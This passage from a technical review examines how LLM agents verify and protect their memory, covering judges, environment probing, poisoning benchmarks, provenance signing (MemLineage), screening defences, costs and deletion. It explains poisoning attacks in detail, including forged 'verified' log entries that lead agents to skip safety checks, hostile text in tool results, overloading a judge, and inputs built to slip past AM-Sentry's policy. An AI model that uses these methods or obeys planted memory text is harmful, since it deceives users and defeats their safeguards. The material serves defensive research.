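They also inspected 800 verdicts by two Qwen models and agreed with 86 per cent of one model's and 83 per cent of the other's. The judges had wrongly accepted 60 memories, but MemGuard's other rules kept 38 of those out of active use. Agents later retrieved 18 of the remaining 22. Twelve influenced an action, and six were linked to a failed task. MemGuard still outperformed ReasoningBank in all eight combinations tested with a judge from another model family, so the benefit doesn't depend on a model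 judging its own family. Agents didn't have to report what someone had said in any of these tests, so the results show better use of experience rather than less false recall.

### Judges that work only during training

VerMem, the agent from *Verifiable Memory*, learns from two judges that Sun and colleagues switch off before use. During training, a local verifier scores each memory operation that passes the program's execution checks. It considers whether the operation is relevant, rests on evidence, advances the task and preserves information. After the task, a global verifier gives one score for the coherence of the evidence ($v_{\text{coh}}$) and another for whether the final memory agrees with what the agent observed ($v_{\text{state}}$). These go into a wider score for the whole attempt:

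$$r = \frac{1}{4}\left(r_{\text{task}} + \frac{r_{\text{sup}} + v_{\text{coh}}}{2} + v_{\text{state}} + r_{\text{eff}}\right)$$

A program computes the other three terms, which measure task success, recall of the supporting facts, and efficiency. The global verifier therefore determines 3/8 of this score. Training makes highly rated operations more likely.

On HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several passages, the version trained without verifiers scored 53.08. Adding the local scores alone raised this to 58.26, adding the wider score alone raised it to 60.18, and adding both raised it to 62.75. The wider score also rewards recall and efficiency, which training without verifiers did not, so the global verifier may not account for all of the gain from that score.

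Training can make an agent less likely to write "Dana chose TAP", but it can't guarantee that the agent won't. VerMem's execution checks still run when the agent is in use, and they are meant to reject a note that its source doesn't support. But checking whether record 3 supports this note requires judging meaning, and the two verifiers that scored evidence during training no longer do so. The verifiers' errors can also affect what the agent learns. If they overlooked missing hedges, training would not discourage the agent from dropping them. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the verifiers' scores may contain such errors. The models in ProMem's fact check can be wrong too, but they still run whenever the system stores a note.

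### Testing whether a memory is still true

If TAP moves its flight from the 16th to the 17th, Record 2 will still be accurate about what Dana wrote, so both a symbolic check and a judge limited to the conversation would pass it. Finding out that the plan no longer works requires new information.

*GLOVE* (Yin and Du, 2026) collects such information when an agent gets a surprising result. Its memory stores each action, the situation in which the agent took it, and the result. After each action, GLOVE looks up earlier results of the same action in the same situation. If the new result was rare or absent among them, GLOVE repeats the action from the same starting point and replaces the old records with the fresh results. It can also wait for several surprising results in a row before running this test, so that one temporary fault doesn't trigger it.

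If an action always has the same result, one repetition is enough. For an action with $K$ possible results, the paper proves that the following number of repetitions is sufficient:

$$\alpha \ge \frac{2(K\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta))}{\varepsilon^2}$$

The estimated probabilities then differ from the true ones by at most $\varepsilon$ in total, except with probability at most $\delta$. With two possible results, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this comes to 220 repetitions. Fewer may be enough in practice, but this large number is why probing suits predictable environments best.

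Yin and Du changed three simulated environments after the agent had built up memories of them. In WebShop, they changed which button closes an advert during a purchase. In FrozenLake, they moved the holes in a grid the agent must cross. In MountainCar, they weakened the engine of a car climbing a hill. The table gives GPT-4o's success rates over 20 rounds before the changes, after the first change and after the second.

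| Environment | Ordinary memory | The same memory with GLOVE |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 85 → 0 → 0 | 85 → 85 → 95 |
| FrozenLake | 85 → 0 → 0 | 80 → 75 → 80 |
| MountainCar | 100 → 100 → 90 | 100 → 100 → 100 |

The gains in the first two environments are far too large to be noise. A system that gradually forgot old memories did less well, scoring 20 per cent after each WebShop change. In another test, the researchers changed the meaning of "warm color" in the shop from yellow to red. An agent with ordinary memory then scored 75, below the 87.5 of an agent with no memory, and adding GLOVE to the ordinary memory raised its score to 93.8. But GLOVE barely helped when Yin and Du swapped the rewards for two destinations in FrozenLake, where Qwen3-30B averaged 47.5 with it and 46.9 without.

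The experimenters planted all the changes, and the agent could repeat an action without lasting consequences. A real assistant shouldn't book Dana's flight twice to check whether booking still works, though it can query a timetable twice. GLOVE also reacts only after an action has produced an unexpected result. Dana's assistant would do better to query the timetable before booking, even if nothing seems wrong.

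Replacing old records works better for a map of the ice than for a conversation. Dana's assistant should append the timetable result to its log and leave record 2 unchanged.

### Dana's trip under all three checks

The table assumes that the symbolic check has labelled fields, the judge receives all the relevant records, and the environment test can query TAP's timetable and bookings.

| Case | Symbolic check | Model judge | Environment test |
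|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant answers "the 14th" after record 2 | Catches it if the store links the two dates | Usually catches it, but may pick the old date | Can't tell which date Dana gave |
| A note drops "probably" from record 1 | Catches it only if a field holds her certainty correctly | Can catch it, but may overlook the hedge as the extractor did | Misses it |
| The assistant answers "You chose TAP" | Catches it if no act is labelled as an acceptance | Can catch it, but may take the hotel request as agreement | Finds no booking, which doesn't show what she chose |
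| "Sounds fine" becomes an acceptance | Passes it | May accept or reject it | Can't tell what she meant |
| TAP moves the flight to the 17th | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it |
| Dana books with TAP by phone, and the assistant says she has no booking | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it |

A symbolic check works better when the fields come from a button or a receipt. A model judge is more useful for free text, especially if it comes from a different model family and sees the messages around the claim. It should also be able to return "unclear", since forcing a yes or no on "sounds fine" would hide the ambiguity. An environment test suits facts that can change without anyone telling the assistant, as long as looking them up has no side effects.

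The three can differ without any being wrong. If the log contains no acceptance but TAP's system shows a booking in Dana's name, the assistant should report both facts: "You have a TAP booking for the 16th, but I have no record of you choosing it with me."

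## How attackers can use the records, the retrieval and the checker

An exact log preserves false information exactly as the assistant received it. Suppose someone sends Dana a forged email on 11 March that appears to come from Iberia and thanks her for choosing its flight to Lisbon on the 16th. The assistant reads her inbox and logs the email with its full text, sender, time and source.

That record then passes every check, because the quotation matches, the sender and date match the fields, the hash chain is intact, and no later record replaces the email. The rule for Dana's airline would still return "no record", because it requires an acceptance that Dana wrote. But a developer might reasonably add a rule that also accepts an airline's confirmation, to cover flights Dana books herself. The program would then conclude that she chose Iberia. The log can show only that an email making this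 claim arrived, so the assistant has to ask Dana or query Iberia's booking system to find out whether it is true.

Screening text before storing it doesn't reliably keep out false statements. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, added 360 plainly worded false statements to LongMemEval's chat histories, three for each of 120 questions. Each looked like an ordinary exchange between the user and the assistant but got a detail wrong, such as how many playlists the user had. The false statements made up 1.2 per cent of the store, and accuracy fell from 85 to 30 per cent. A four-stage filter had examined every statement first and rejected none. In a separate test, the same filter caught 83 per cent of hidden instructions, while flagging only 1.5 per cent of harmless texts that contained suspicious words. Hidden instructions have a recognisable form, but the filter could detect a false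 number only if it already had the correct one.

### What the attacker can reach

Memory poisoning covers attackers with very different powers.

| The attacker can reach | Example | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation | Someone who shares a group chat with the assistant | Their own messages |
| Documents the agent reads | Anyone who can email Dana or edit a web page she uses | The document's content and perhaps its apparent sender |
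| The store itself | An insider or a compromised plug-in | The text and possibly the speaker, time and trust label |

In 2024, AgentPoison showed that an attacker with access to an agent's store could plant records that the agent would later retrieve when a query contained a chosen trigger phrase. In 2025, MINJA showed that an attacker without that access could use ordinary queries to get an agent to save harmful examples itself.

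More recent studies focus on documents, because an assistant that handles email has to read what strangers send. *MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents without defences, and poisoned memories shifted between 55 and 67 per cent of their responses toward the attacker's goal. The rates were higher when the hostile text came through a tool or another agent than through the user's messages.

### Writing, retrieval and use

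A planted statement changes what an agent does only if the agent stores it, later retrieves it and then acts on it. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) measures the three steps separately and treats retrieval as a diagnostic, not as evidence that the attack worked. The chance of the whole attack succeeding is

$$P(\text{stored}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{stored}) \times P(\text{used} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

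If each step succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the whole attack succeeds only 51 per cent of the time.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 3,240 cases in which an agent meets hostile content while working with files, email, calendars and similar material. The reported average attack success rate of 50.46 per cent measures only how often the planted instruction was then found in the agent's memory. To test whether stored instructions affected later responses, the researchers asked a related question in a new session. Among cases where the agent had stored the instruction, its response followed that instruction 41.05 per cent of the time on average.

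The table gives both rates for two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes. Multiplying them gives the share of all attempts that passed both tests.

| Type of hostile content | OpenClaw: stored | Followed, if stored | Both | Hermes: stored | Followed, if stored | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command to remember something | 18.3% | 44.2% | 8.1% | 42.7% | 86.3% | 36.8% |
| Command that takes effect after a common reply | 67.9% | 13.8% | 9.4% | 76.0% | 92.8% | 70.5% |
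| Claim repeated until a summary includes it | 45.1% | 11.3% | 5.1% | 85.2% | 69.9% | 59.5% |
| Plausible false fact | 8.3% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 64.5% | 42.1% | 27.2% |
| Invented record of past success | 31.7% | 11.7% | 3.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% | 26.0% |
| Bad step in a reusable procedure | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.3% | 61.7% | 36.0% |
| Average | 34.3% | 17.4% | 5.3% | 66.7% | 64.7% | 42.7% |

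The average for the full sequence is therefore about 24 per cent across the two agents, less than half the headline figure, and the agents differ eightfold. Hermes saves more freely and loads its memory into every new session, whereas OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model calls a search tool. The row for plausible false facts is closest to the forged Iberia email, and in that row the agents differ more than fiftyfold.

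Both agents used the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so these differences come from the surrounding software. Other models might give different rates. For email, Slack and web pages, the benchmark put the hostile text in a block labelled as untrusted, which real systems may not do.

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tracked a single planted instruction for longer. An agent worked through a series of ordinary tasks, such as office work or banking. The researchers added hostile text to one tool result in the first task and didn't intervene again. The table gives percentages for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna over 93 series, first with plain hostile text and then with text that another model refined against each memory system.

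| Memory system | Stored | Reached the context in later tasks | Later tasks affected | Series affected at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9 → 97.9 | 89.8 → 93.4 | 21.0 → 44.0 | 45.7 → 71.0 |
| Graphiti | 98.4 → 100.0 | 33.4 → 30.6 | 7.8 → 9.3 | 24.7 → 30.1 |
| Letta | 98.9 → 95.7 | 64.9 → 72.2 | 15.3 → 46.3 | 16.7 → 50.5 |
| Mem0 | 60.8 → 77.4 | 56.7 → 71.7 | 7.9 → 21.0 | 14.5 → 39.8 |
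| Memora | 97.9 → 98.9 | 86.2 → 92.8 | 20.4 → 29.8 | 38.7 → 66.7 |

Four of the five systems stored nearly all the plain hostile text, which then affected 8 to 21 per cent of later tasks, depending on the system. In A-MEM, the text reached the context in 89.8 per cent of later tasks, and the agent acted on it in 23.4 per cent of those, which gives the 21.0 per cent in the table. Refining the text had little effect on how much of it these four systems stored. In Letta, it mainly increased how often the agent acted on the retrieved text, from 24 to 64 per cent of the time.

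These results show a drawback of keeping exact text. Mem0's extraction removed the plain version of the hostile text entirely in about four runs out of ten. In one run, Graphiti had stored the hostile text word for word, but its search returned extracted facts that left it out. Memora can follow links from its facts back to the original text, and the hostile text reached its context far more often. The same links that would recover Dana's "probably" can also recover an attacker's words. The five systems differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from exact text.

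Hostile text also spreads within a store. When an agent acts on a planted instruction, it may save a record of what it did, and that record also contains the instruction. On average, 28 per cent of the retrievals that contained hostile material included such a copy with plain text, and 50 per cent did with refined text. Deleting the original email would leave those copies in place unless each one links back to it.

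A long, harmless history weakened the attacks. When the researchers first loaded about 48 unrelated chat sessions and mixed several kinds of work, the hostile text affected at most 5.3 per cent of later tasks, and none with Letta. But with Memora, it still affected at least one later task in 45 per cent of the runs.

The two benchmarks define "attack success rate" and "retrieval success rate" differently, so their results are easy to confuse. Dash and colleagues count an attack as successful when the agent stores the instruction, and retrieval as successful when a later response follows that instruction. Yang and colleagues count an attack as successful when the agent obeys in the same session, and retrieval as successful when the text reaches the context window.

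### Ranking records by source

If screening can't detect a false statement, the search can at least give less weight to records from untrusted sources. Karunanidhi's memory system, Aegis, adds a term for trust to its ranking score. Leaving out the other terms, a record with similarity $s$ and trust $t$ scores $as + bt$, so an untrusted record $u$ outranks a trusted record $v$ when

$$s_u - s_v > \frac{b}{a}\,(t_v - t_u)$$

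With the default settings, the right-hand side was 0.175. The false statements were worded much like the questions, which raised their similarity by 0.32. The trust term was therefore too weak to stop them, and the defence made no detectable difference in the experiment.

Karunanidhi then raised the weight on trust until an untrusted record lost 0.245 points, in a score where similarity could add at most 0.45. An untrusted record now needed a similarity lead of about 0.54 to outrank a trusted one. Accuracy recovered from 31.7 to 70.0 per cent in a test where most of the untrusted records were harmless. But when the evidence for the right answer also came from untrusted sources, none of it ranked high enough to be used for any of the 120 questions, and accuracy fell to 4.2 per cent.

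Dana's assistant would run into this problem often, because airlines and hotels are outside sources but their emails are the best evidence of her bookings. A ranking strict enough to push the forged Iberia email far down the results could do the same to a genuine notice that TAP had moved her flight. Karunanidhi suggests reserving a limited number of places for untrusted records instead of lowering their scores, but hasn't built this. The results reflect badly on Karunanidhi's own product, which makes them easier to believe.

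### Attacks on provenance, rules and checks

Exact records and symbolic checks add components that an attacker can target. Researchers have demonstrated some of these attacks, while others are still theoretical.

| Target | What the attacker would do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance fields | Mark a planted record as the agent's own | Demonstrated |
| Rules and schemas | Change what counts as evidence | Demonstrated for an agent's saved procedures, argued for a checker's rules |
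| The model that fills in fields | Write text that leads it to store a chosen value | Demonstrated for models that write memories, argued for models that judge where a memory came from |
| The checker's time and space limits | Send more than it can process | Argued |
| Trust in checked records | Get one false record accepted, then rely on its status | Demonstrated for an agent's trust in its own log, argued for labels that a checker adds |

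*Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates an attack that forges the provenance of records. An attacker who can write to the store adds entries that resemble the agent's own log of past decisions. These forged entries record that the agent has already carried out some safety check, and further entries cite them as precedent. Each entry names the agent as its source and is labelled "verified", so a check that reads only those fields accepts it. The attack succeeded in up to 100 per cent of trials against agents without defences. It also got past a defence that rejects records that disagree with the majority, because the forged entries had become the majority.

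In Dana's case, an attacker might forge a record that the assistant had already confirmed the airline with her. The assistant would then have no reason to ask. Signing each record with the agent's key would stop an outsider, who wouldn't have the key, from adding this record directly to the database. It wouldn't stop a compromised plug-in from getting the agent to write the record, because the agent would sign it.

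The researchers' defence, SENTINEL, has five filters. Four look at suspicious words, the source, the trust level and known patterns. The fifth examines the structure of any entry that resembles a record of the agent's reasoning and combines five signs of forgery into a score. SENTINEL cut the attack's success rate to as low as 0 per cent and flagged none of 326 genuine entries, though with that sample size the true rate of false alarms could still be almost 1 per cent. The forged entries also came from a small set of templates. Karamchandani and colleagues left testing against attackers who fully know the defence to future work, and a structural filter may do worse against entries written specifically to avoid it.

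Changing a rule would be more powerful than forging one record, because every later check would correctly apply the bad rule. If the assistant could edit its own rule file, an attacker might get it to count any hotel request as an acceptance. The closest demonstration is the last attack in Dash and colleagues' benchmark, where Hermes saved a procedure with a hostile step and later followed it. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping rules and field definitions where the agent can't write, as L3M does with its log.

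Hostile text can also reach the model that turns words into fields. Dash and colleagues' results show models following instructions in a document about what to save. Karunanidhi's false statements imitated exchanges between the user and the assistant, so a model that inferred the speaker from the text would attribute someone else's words to the user. Copying the sender from the mail system or chat program avoids this error, though it can't detect a forged address.

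An attacker could overload a checker with long records or many of them. If the system accepts records it doesn't have time to check, false ones get in. If it rejects them, the attacker can block true ones. Dash and colleagues point to a related weakness in consolidation, which often starts when the text in the context window reaches a set length. An outsider who controls the length of a document can therefore influence when the agent summarises, and ensure that hostile text is present when it does.

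Evidence is mixed on whether passing a check makes a false record more persuasive. Karamchandani and colleagues' agents skipped safety steps because their own logs listed the steps as complete. But in Kwon's access tests, a forged reference to a "system of record" made no difference, perhaps because the models already trusted most flat statements. A label such as "checked" should at least specify what the program checked. "This email arrived on 11 March" would be accurate for the Iberia message, whereas "verified" would suggest that Dana chose the airline.

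### How MemLineage traces a record to its source

An attacker can also rely on the agent to disguise the forgery. If the assistant summarises the forged email as "Dana flies with Iberia on the 16th", the summary is a genuine note by the assistant, with a valid signature. *Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes a four-step defence designed for this case.

1. **Signing.** Each writer, such as the user or the agent, has a secret key and signs every record it adds. The signature covers the text, the writer, the time, the trust label and the list of earlier records behind it. Changing any of these makes the signature invalid.
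2. **Logging.** The system stores a hash of each record in a Merkle log. This combines hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one hash represents the whole log. With four records, a program can prove that record 3 is in the log using only the hash of record 4 and the combined hash of records 1 and 2. A deletion adds a marker and leaves the original hash in place.
3. **Tracing.** When the agent writes a note, the system links it to the records that were in the context window at the time. Each link has a weight from 0 to 1 for how much that record influenced the note.
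4. **Refusing.** Before a sensitive action such as a payment, the system looks up where the details came from. If they descend from an untrusted source, it can refuse, ask the user, or try again without the untrusted text.

Labels run from 0 for trusted records to 3 for outside material, with 1 and 2 for notes derived from trusted and untrusted records. A note $c$ takes the worst label among the records that influenced it strongly enough:

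$$\ell(c) = \max_{p\,:\,w(p,c) > \tau} \ell(p)$$

Here $w(p,c)$ is the weight of the link from record $p$ to note $c$, and $\tau$ is a threshold. If no link exceeds the threshold, the note gets the label 0. The table applies this rule to the forged email with $\tau = 0.3$.

| Item | Linked to | Label if the email's weight is 0.9 | Label if it is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record 2 (now the 16th) | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
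| Forged email | Nothing | 3 | 3 |
| Summary naming Iberia | Record 2 (weight 0.5) and the email | 3 | 0 |
| Payment note | The summary (weight 0.8) | 3 | 0 |

In the third column, the system refuses the payment. In the fourth, one low weight removes the warning from the summary and everything derived from it.

Ouyang and Hou prove that an untrusted label persists along any chain of notes whose links all exceed the threshold. If a note is untrusted and its link to the next note exceeds the threshold, the rule makes the next note untrusted too, and the proof repeats this step along the chain. The guarantee therefore depends on the system recording the right links and giving them high enough weights.

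MemLineage can get these weights in three ways. The simplest gives a weight of 1 to everything in the model's context. This keeps the warning as long as the system knows what the model read, but it also marks harmless notes that the model wrote while an outside document was in its context. The second method asks a language model to judge each record's influence, and the third reads the answering model's internal attention. MemLineage uses the first method in its main tests and leaves the third for later work.

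A judge may become less certain as notes move further from the source. In one test, the weights start at 0.9 and fall by 30 per cent at each step, to 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the warning disappears at the fifth note. Raising the threshold makes the system less safe, because more links then fall below it and are not counted.

When the judge's connection fails or times out, the system records a low weight, which Ouyang and Hou describe as the safe response. This also seems to be a mistake, because their own rule drops the untrusted parent when the weight is below the threshold, which can turn a hostile summary into a trusted one. An attacker might exploit this by overloading the judge. This attack is inferred from the design and has not been demonstrated, because the tests use a scripted judge.

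### What MemLineage stopped

Ouyang and Hou first ran three scripted attacks that involve no language model.

| Attack | No defence | Signatures and log only | MemLineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unregistered writer plants a record | Succeeds | Blocked | Blocked |
| The agent saves a hostile record under its own key | Succeeds | Succeeds | Blocked |
| The agent summarises a hostile source | Succeeds | Succeeds | Blocked |

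The table shows why signatures alone aren't enough, but each cell reports a test of the mechanism, which is weak evidence of success rates in practice. The tests with real models were small. GPT-5.3-Codex took the forbidden action in five of 20 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage, though a true rate of up to 16 per cent would fit that result. GPT-5.4-mini took it in two of ten trials without a defence and in none with a defence. GPT-5.2 never took it.

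The researchers also tested three ways an attacker could get around MemLineage. The attack succeeded when the system failed to record the untrusted parent, gave it a weight of 0.2, or followed a chain of five summaries with fading weights. Stricter settings blocked all three attacks. One of these settings refuses any sensitive action based on a memory with no recorded parents. It also blocked a legitimate instruction that the user had stored directly, so Dana might have to confirm such requests again.

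Refusing an action doesn't complete the user's task. In six banking tests with an agent set up to be vulnerable, the attack succeeded every time without a defence and never with MemLineage. When MemLineage only refused actions, the agent completed two of the six genuine tasks, the same as with no defence. Removing the untrusted text and trying again raised this to four, but the system had to block 31 calls. Replacing the attacker's payment details with trusted ones also led to four completed tasks, with only four blocked calls. The researchers took the trusted details from the benchmark's own answers. A real assistant would need a reliable source for them, such as a bank's invoice records.

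Tracing the source of each detail is less restrictive than distrusting everything near an outside document. In 13 scripted cases that mixed trusted and untrusted material, distrusting the whole context blocked every intended action. Tracing each detail allowed nine of those actions and still kept out all 13 of the attacker's values.

MemLineage's main weakness against false recall is that it controls only actions and deliberately lets an agent use outside material to answer ordinary questions. The assistant might refuse to pay Iberia and still tell Dana that she had chosen it. The model receives a label with each retrieved record, but most models in Kwon's tests ignored a similar attribution. A developer could fix this by treating any statement about what Dana decided as a sensitive action, with her own messages as the only permitted source.

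### Screening what the agent saves and retrieves

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested attacks much like the forged email. They gave five memory agents a simulated week of office messages, then sent each one hostile emails or calendar invitations. Across four language models, the agents stored the hostile content about 98 per cent of the time. On average, about 60 per cent of the attacks later changed what the agent did, though the paper doesn't make clear whether that is a share of all attacks or only of those where the agent retrieved the hostile memory.

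An ordinary screening detector built on a GPT model caught 85 per cent of the messages that gave firm orders, but only 6 per cent of those that stated false facts or made polite requests. Dash and colleagues found a similar weakness in their best detector, which caught 84 per cent of attacks with recognisable commands but 43 per cent of those without.

Torres and colleagues' defence, AM-Sentry, screens memories when the agent saves them and again when it retrieves them. Under the strictest saving policy, a model scores each memory on seven points, including its source, possible harm and conflicts with other memories. A program combines the scores, and a second model checks for signs that the text manipulated the first model. At retrieval, another model removes memories that are irrelevant, contain instructions, contradict trusted information or make unverifiable claims from untrusted sources.

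The strictest saving policy let in an average of 15 per cent of the harder, politely worded attacks with three of the models. It let in 77 per cent with Llama 3.1 8B, which struggled with the detailed format. Adding the retrieval screen reduced successful attacks to below 12 per cent for the first three models and to 20 per cent for Llama.

The measured loss of usefulness was small. For A-MEM, scores for matching the reference answers (on a scale from 0 to 1) barely changed with DeepSeek and fell by 0.01 to 0.04 with the other models. Llama lost some accuracy because it also rejected legitimate memories. The test week was synthetic, so it may not show how often the screen would drop a real airline notice as an unverifiable outside claim.

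Torres and colleagues chose the scoring weights by intuition and tested only attackers who didn't know about the defence. The middle saving policy shows why that matters. It admits a memory if

$$0.6u + 0.4r > 0.4 \qquad \text{and} \qquad t(1-o) < 0.6$$

where $u$ is usefulness, $r$ reliability, $t$ how much the memory resembles an instruction, and $o$ how trustworthy its origin is. An instruction from an untrusted email has $t = 1$ and $o = 0.2$, so it scores 0.8 on the second test and fails. But the policy sets $t$ to 0 for any fact, so no fact can fail that test, whatever its source. If the judge rated the forged Iberia email as a useful fact with no reliability, it would score 0.6 on the first test and 0 on the second, and the assistant would save it.

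## What exactness costs

Extracting notes from Dana's messages requires a model call, while saving the messages word for word doesn't. But each question then costs more to answer from the exact text, because the answering model has to read longer passages. An measured both costs in the LoCoMo comparison of verbatim chunks and extracted facts. GPT-4o mini extracted the facts, and GPT-4o answered the questions. The amounts are in US dollars at OpenAI's list prices of May 2026.

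| | Verbatim chunks | Extracted facts |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting from 2,938 messages | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Answering 699 questions | 3.84 | 2.20 |
| Total | 3.84 | 2.33 |
| Correct answers | 307 | 196 |
| Cost per 1,000 questions | 5.49 | 3.33 |
| Cost per 1,000 correct answers | 12.5 | 11.9 |

Chunks cost 65 per cent more per question, mainly because their prompts were longer (2,127 tokens against 1,191). But they also produced 57 per cent more correct answers, so each correct answer cost only about 5 per cent more.

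### When a wrong answer has a price

Cost per correct answer counts only the money spent on models. If each incorrect answer also costs the user $p$ dollars, the totals are

$$\text{chunks: } 3.84 + 392p \qquad \text{extracted facts: } 2.33 + 503p$$

They are equal when $p$ = 1.51/111, or about 1.4 cents.

| Price of an incorrect answer | Chunks, total in dollars | Extracted facts, total in dollars |
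|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.84 | 2.33 |
| 1 cent | 7.76 | 7.36 |
| 10 cents | 43.04 | 52.63 |
| 1 dollar | 395.84 | 505.33 |

Checking one wrong date would take more than 1.4 cents' worth of Dana's time, so chunks are better value for questions like these. Her question about the airline is different because the history doesn't record a choice of airline. On LoCoMo's unanswerable questions, the chunk pipeline gave false answers 8.5 percentage points more often than the extraction pipeline. If every error costs the same, chunks remain cheaper overall until about 65 per cent of questions are unanswerable. If a false answer to an unanswerable question costs ten times as much as other errors, perhaps because the assistant books a flight based on it, that limit falls to about 16 per cent.

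The choice also depends on the answering model. At GPT-4o mini's prices, the same tokens would cost 23 cents with chunks and 27 cents with extracted facts, because extraction would make up about half of the 27 cents. Chunks were still far more accurate with that model.

An's cost measurement also used about one question for every four messages, which is probably far more than a real assistant gets. Extraction costs money on every message but saves money only when someone asks a question. It would break even at one question for every 53 messages with GPT-4o answering, and at about one for every three with GPT-4o mini.

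### Tokens and delay when answering

Wang and colleagues, who built MemMachine, report that it used 4.20 million input tokens on LoCoMo, compared with 19.21 million for Mem0. They credit the saving to avoiding a model call for every message. But Mem0's reported output was only 14,840 tokens, or fewer than ten for each of the 1,540 scored questions. That is too few to include many extracted notes, so the totals probably cover only answering. If so, Mem0 used more tokens because it gave the answering model longer prompts, the opposite of what An found with extracted facts. The amount a system retrieves can affect token use more than whether it stores notes or exact text.

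MemMachine can also have a model plan the search. Choosing a search method takes about 1,240 tokens, and a question that needs several lookups in sequence takes about 5,700 in all. Planning the search raised accuracy from 91.2 to 93.2 per cent on the multi-fact questions of HotpotQA, but on LoCoMo accuracy fell from 90.5 to 90.2 per cent.

In An's tests, the call to GPT-4o took about 2.5 seconds per question. Embedding and reranking added 0.27 seconds to a simple search over chunks and 2.4 seconds to the extraction pipeline. The extraction run also searched more deeply, so the difference doesn't show that extracted facts are slower to search.

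### Storage, signatures and replay

Exact text takes little space compared with its search index. A 512-character chunk of plain English takes about 512 bytes, while an embedding of 1,024 four-byte numbers takes 4,096 bytes. A system that stores extracted facts beside the chunks needs embeddings for those too.

Short event logs also take little time to write and replay, and little space to store. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025), which describes a toolkit for building coding agents, gives timings from 433 conversations containing 39,870 events. Writing an event took a median of 0.20 milliseconds. Replaying a conversation took a median of 4.1 milliseconds, and the longest conversation, with 358 events, took 18.9 milliseconds. The median conversation occupied 380 kilobytes. A model call takes between 1 and 30 seconds, so the log would add no noticeable delay.

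If replay time kept growing at the same rate, a log of a million events would take nearly a minute to replay. ActiveGraph would replay the whole log, and Nakajima acknowledges that long runs will eventually need checkpoints but gives no timings. A checkpoint, or snapshot, saves the state after a certain event so that a replay can start there. *ESAA-Conversational* (2026) describes a shared event log for coding agents and tests it on 570 events, but leaves snapshots to future work.

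The OpenHands timings also apply only if no model has to interpret the events again. If one did, 358 calls in a row would take between six minutes and three hours. ActiveGraph avoids these calls by storing the responses, which take more space as the run grows. Changing a prompt still means repeating the affected calls. For Dana's log, repeating them to correct a bad extraction rule could be affordable, since An's whole extraction run cost 13 cents.

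Tracking provenance adds little delay. In MemLineage, the defence that signs records and traces their sources, Ouyang and Hou measured a median of 0.21 milliseconds to write a record and 0.72 milliseconds to check and label eight retrieved ones. Proving that a record was in the log took 0.016 milliseconds with 16 records and 0.30 milliseconds with 256.

That last increase is much steeper than logarithmic, which is how Ouyang and Hou describe the growth in proof time. A log 16 times larger should have doubled the time, but it took 18 times as long. At that rate, a proof from a log of a million records would take more than a second, though storing intermediate hashes should prevent this. At ordinary log sizes, MemLineage's optional model judge adds more overhead because it requires a model call for every write.

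### People have to maintain the fields

An's extractor began with five types of note for work tasks, such as decisions and reminders. An added three more for attributes, events and relationships in personal conversations. Dana's log would need similar changes. If a developer adds a field for tentative acceptances, someone must decide what it should contain for earlier acceptances. A person or a model can work this out from the original messages, but only by rereading them.

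Nakajima considers changes to the event format a burden, even with tools to convert old events. ActiveGraph's developers must also write code that gives the same result on every replay, and the system detects violations only during a replay. Nakajima doesn't measure how many hours this work takes.

The OpenHands figures give a rough idea of how often upkeep goes wrong. During a 15-day rollout, the new version with an event log had 30.0 system errors per 1,000 conversations, compared with 78.0 for the old version. Most of the remaining errors came from one bug in the component that replaces old events with summaries. The bug appeared after a model provider added restrictions on the messages it would accept. Even when the log itself never changes, the code around it has to be updated as outside services change.

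### Permanent records and deletion

Suppose Dana asks her assistant on 20 March to forget the Lisbon trip. By then, the trip may be in the log, an extracted note, several embeddings, a snapshot and a cache of recent answers. Ding and colleagues include deletion propagation among five properties that a long-running agent should preserve, meaning that a deletion should also apply to whatever the agent derived from the deleted record.

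An append-only log makes even the first step difficult. L3M, Eisenach and colleagues' system for keeping agents' logs in Git, lets users retire an agent and later delete its inbox and its copy of its instructions, but the log remains. MemLineage keeps a record's hash even after the record is deleted, so that an attacker can't remove a record unnoticed. This also makes it harder to honour Dana's request completely.

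Careless deletion can also cause false recall. If the system erases only record 2, the next replay brings back the tentative date of 14 March, which Dana had already replaced. The system should either erase the March date too or add an event that withdraws it without naming the new date.

A hash chain still works after a record's text is erased if the system keeps the record's hash. In the earlier toy chain, record 1 had the hash 368. Someone who has that number but not the text of record 1 can still calculate 447 for record 2 and 800 for record 3, but can no longer check record 1. The hash of a short message may reveal its text. An attacker who suspects that Dana wrote "I'll probably fly to Lisbon on the 14th" could hash the sentence with each possible date and see which result matches the stored hash. The system can prevent this by adding a long random value to each record before hashing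 it, and erasing that value along with the text.

### What summaries keep after deletion

In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether deleted information survives elsewhere in an agent's memory. They planted random codes such as "XQ7-VIOLET-3829" in LongMemEval chat histories. The agent's memory held either the user's exact messages or key facts that a model extracted from them. The researchers asked for the codes directly, asked what the agent remembered about the user, and sent fake debugging commands.

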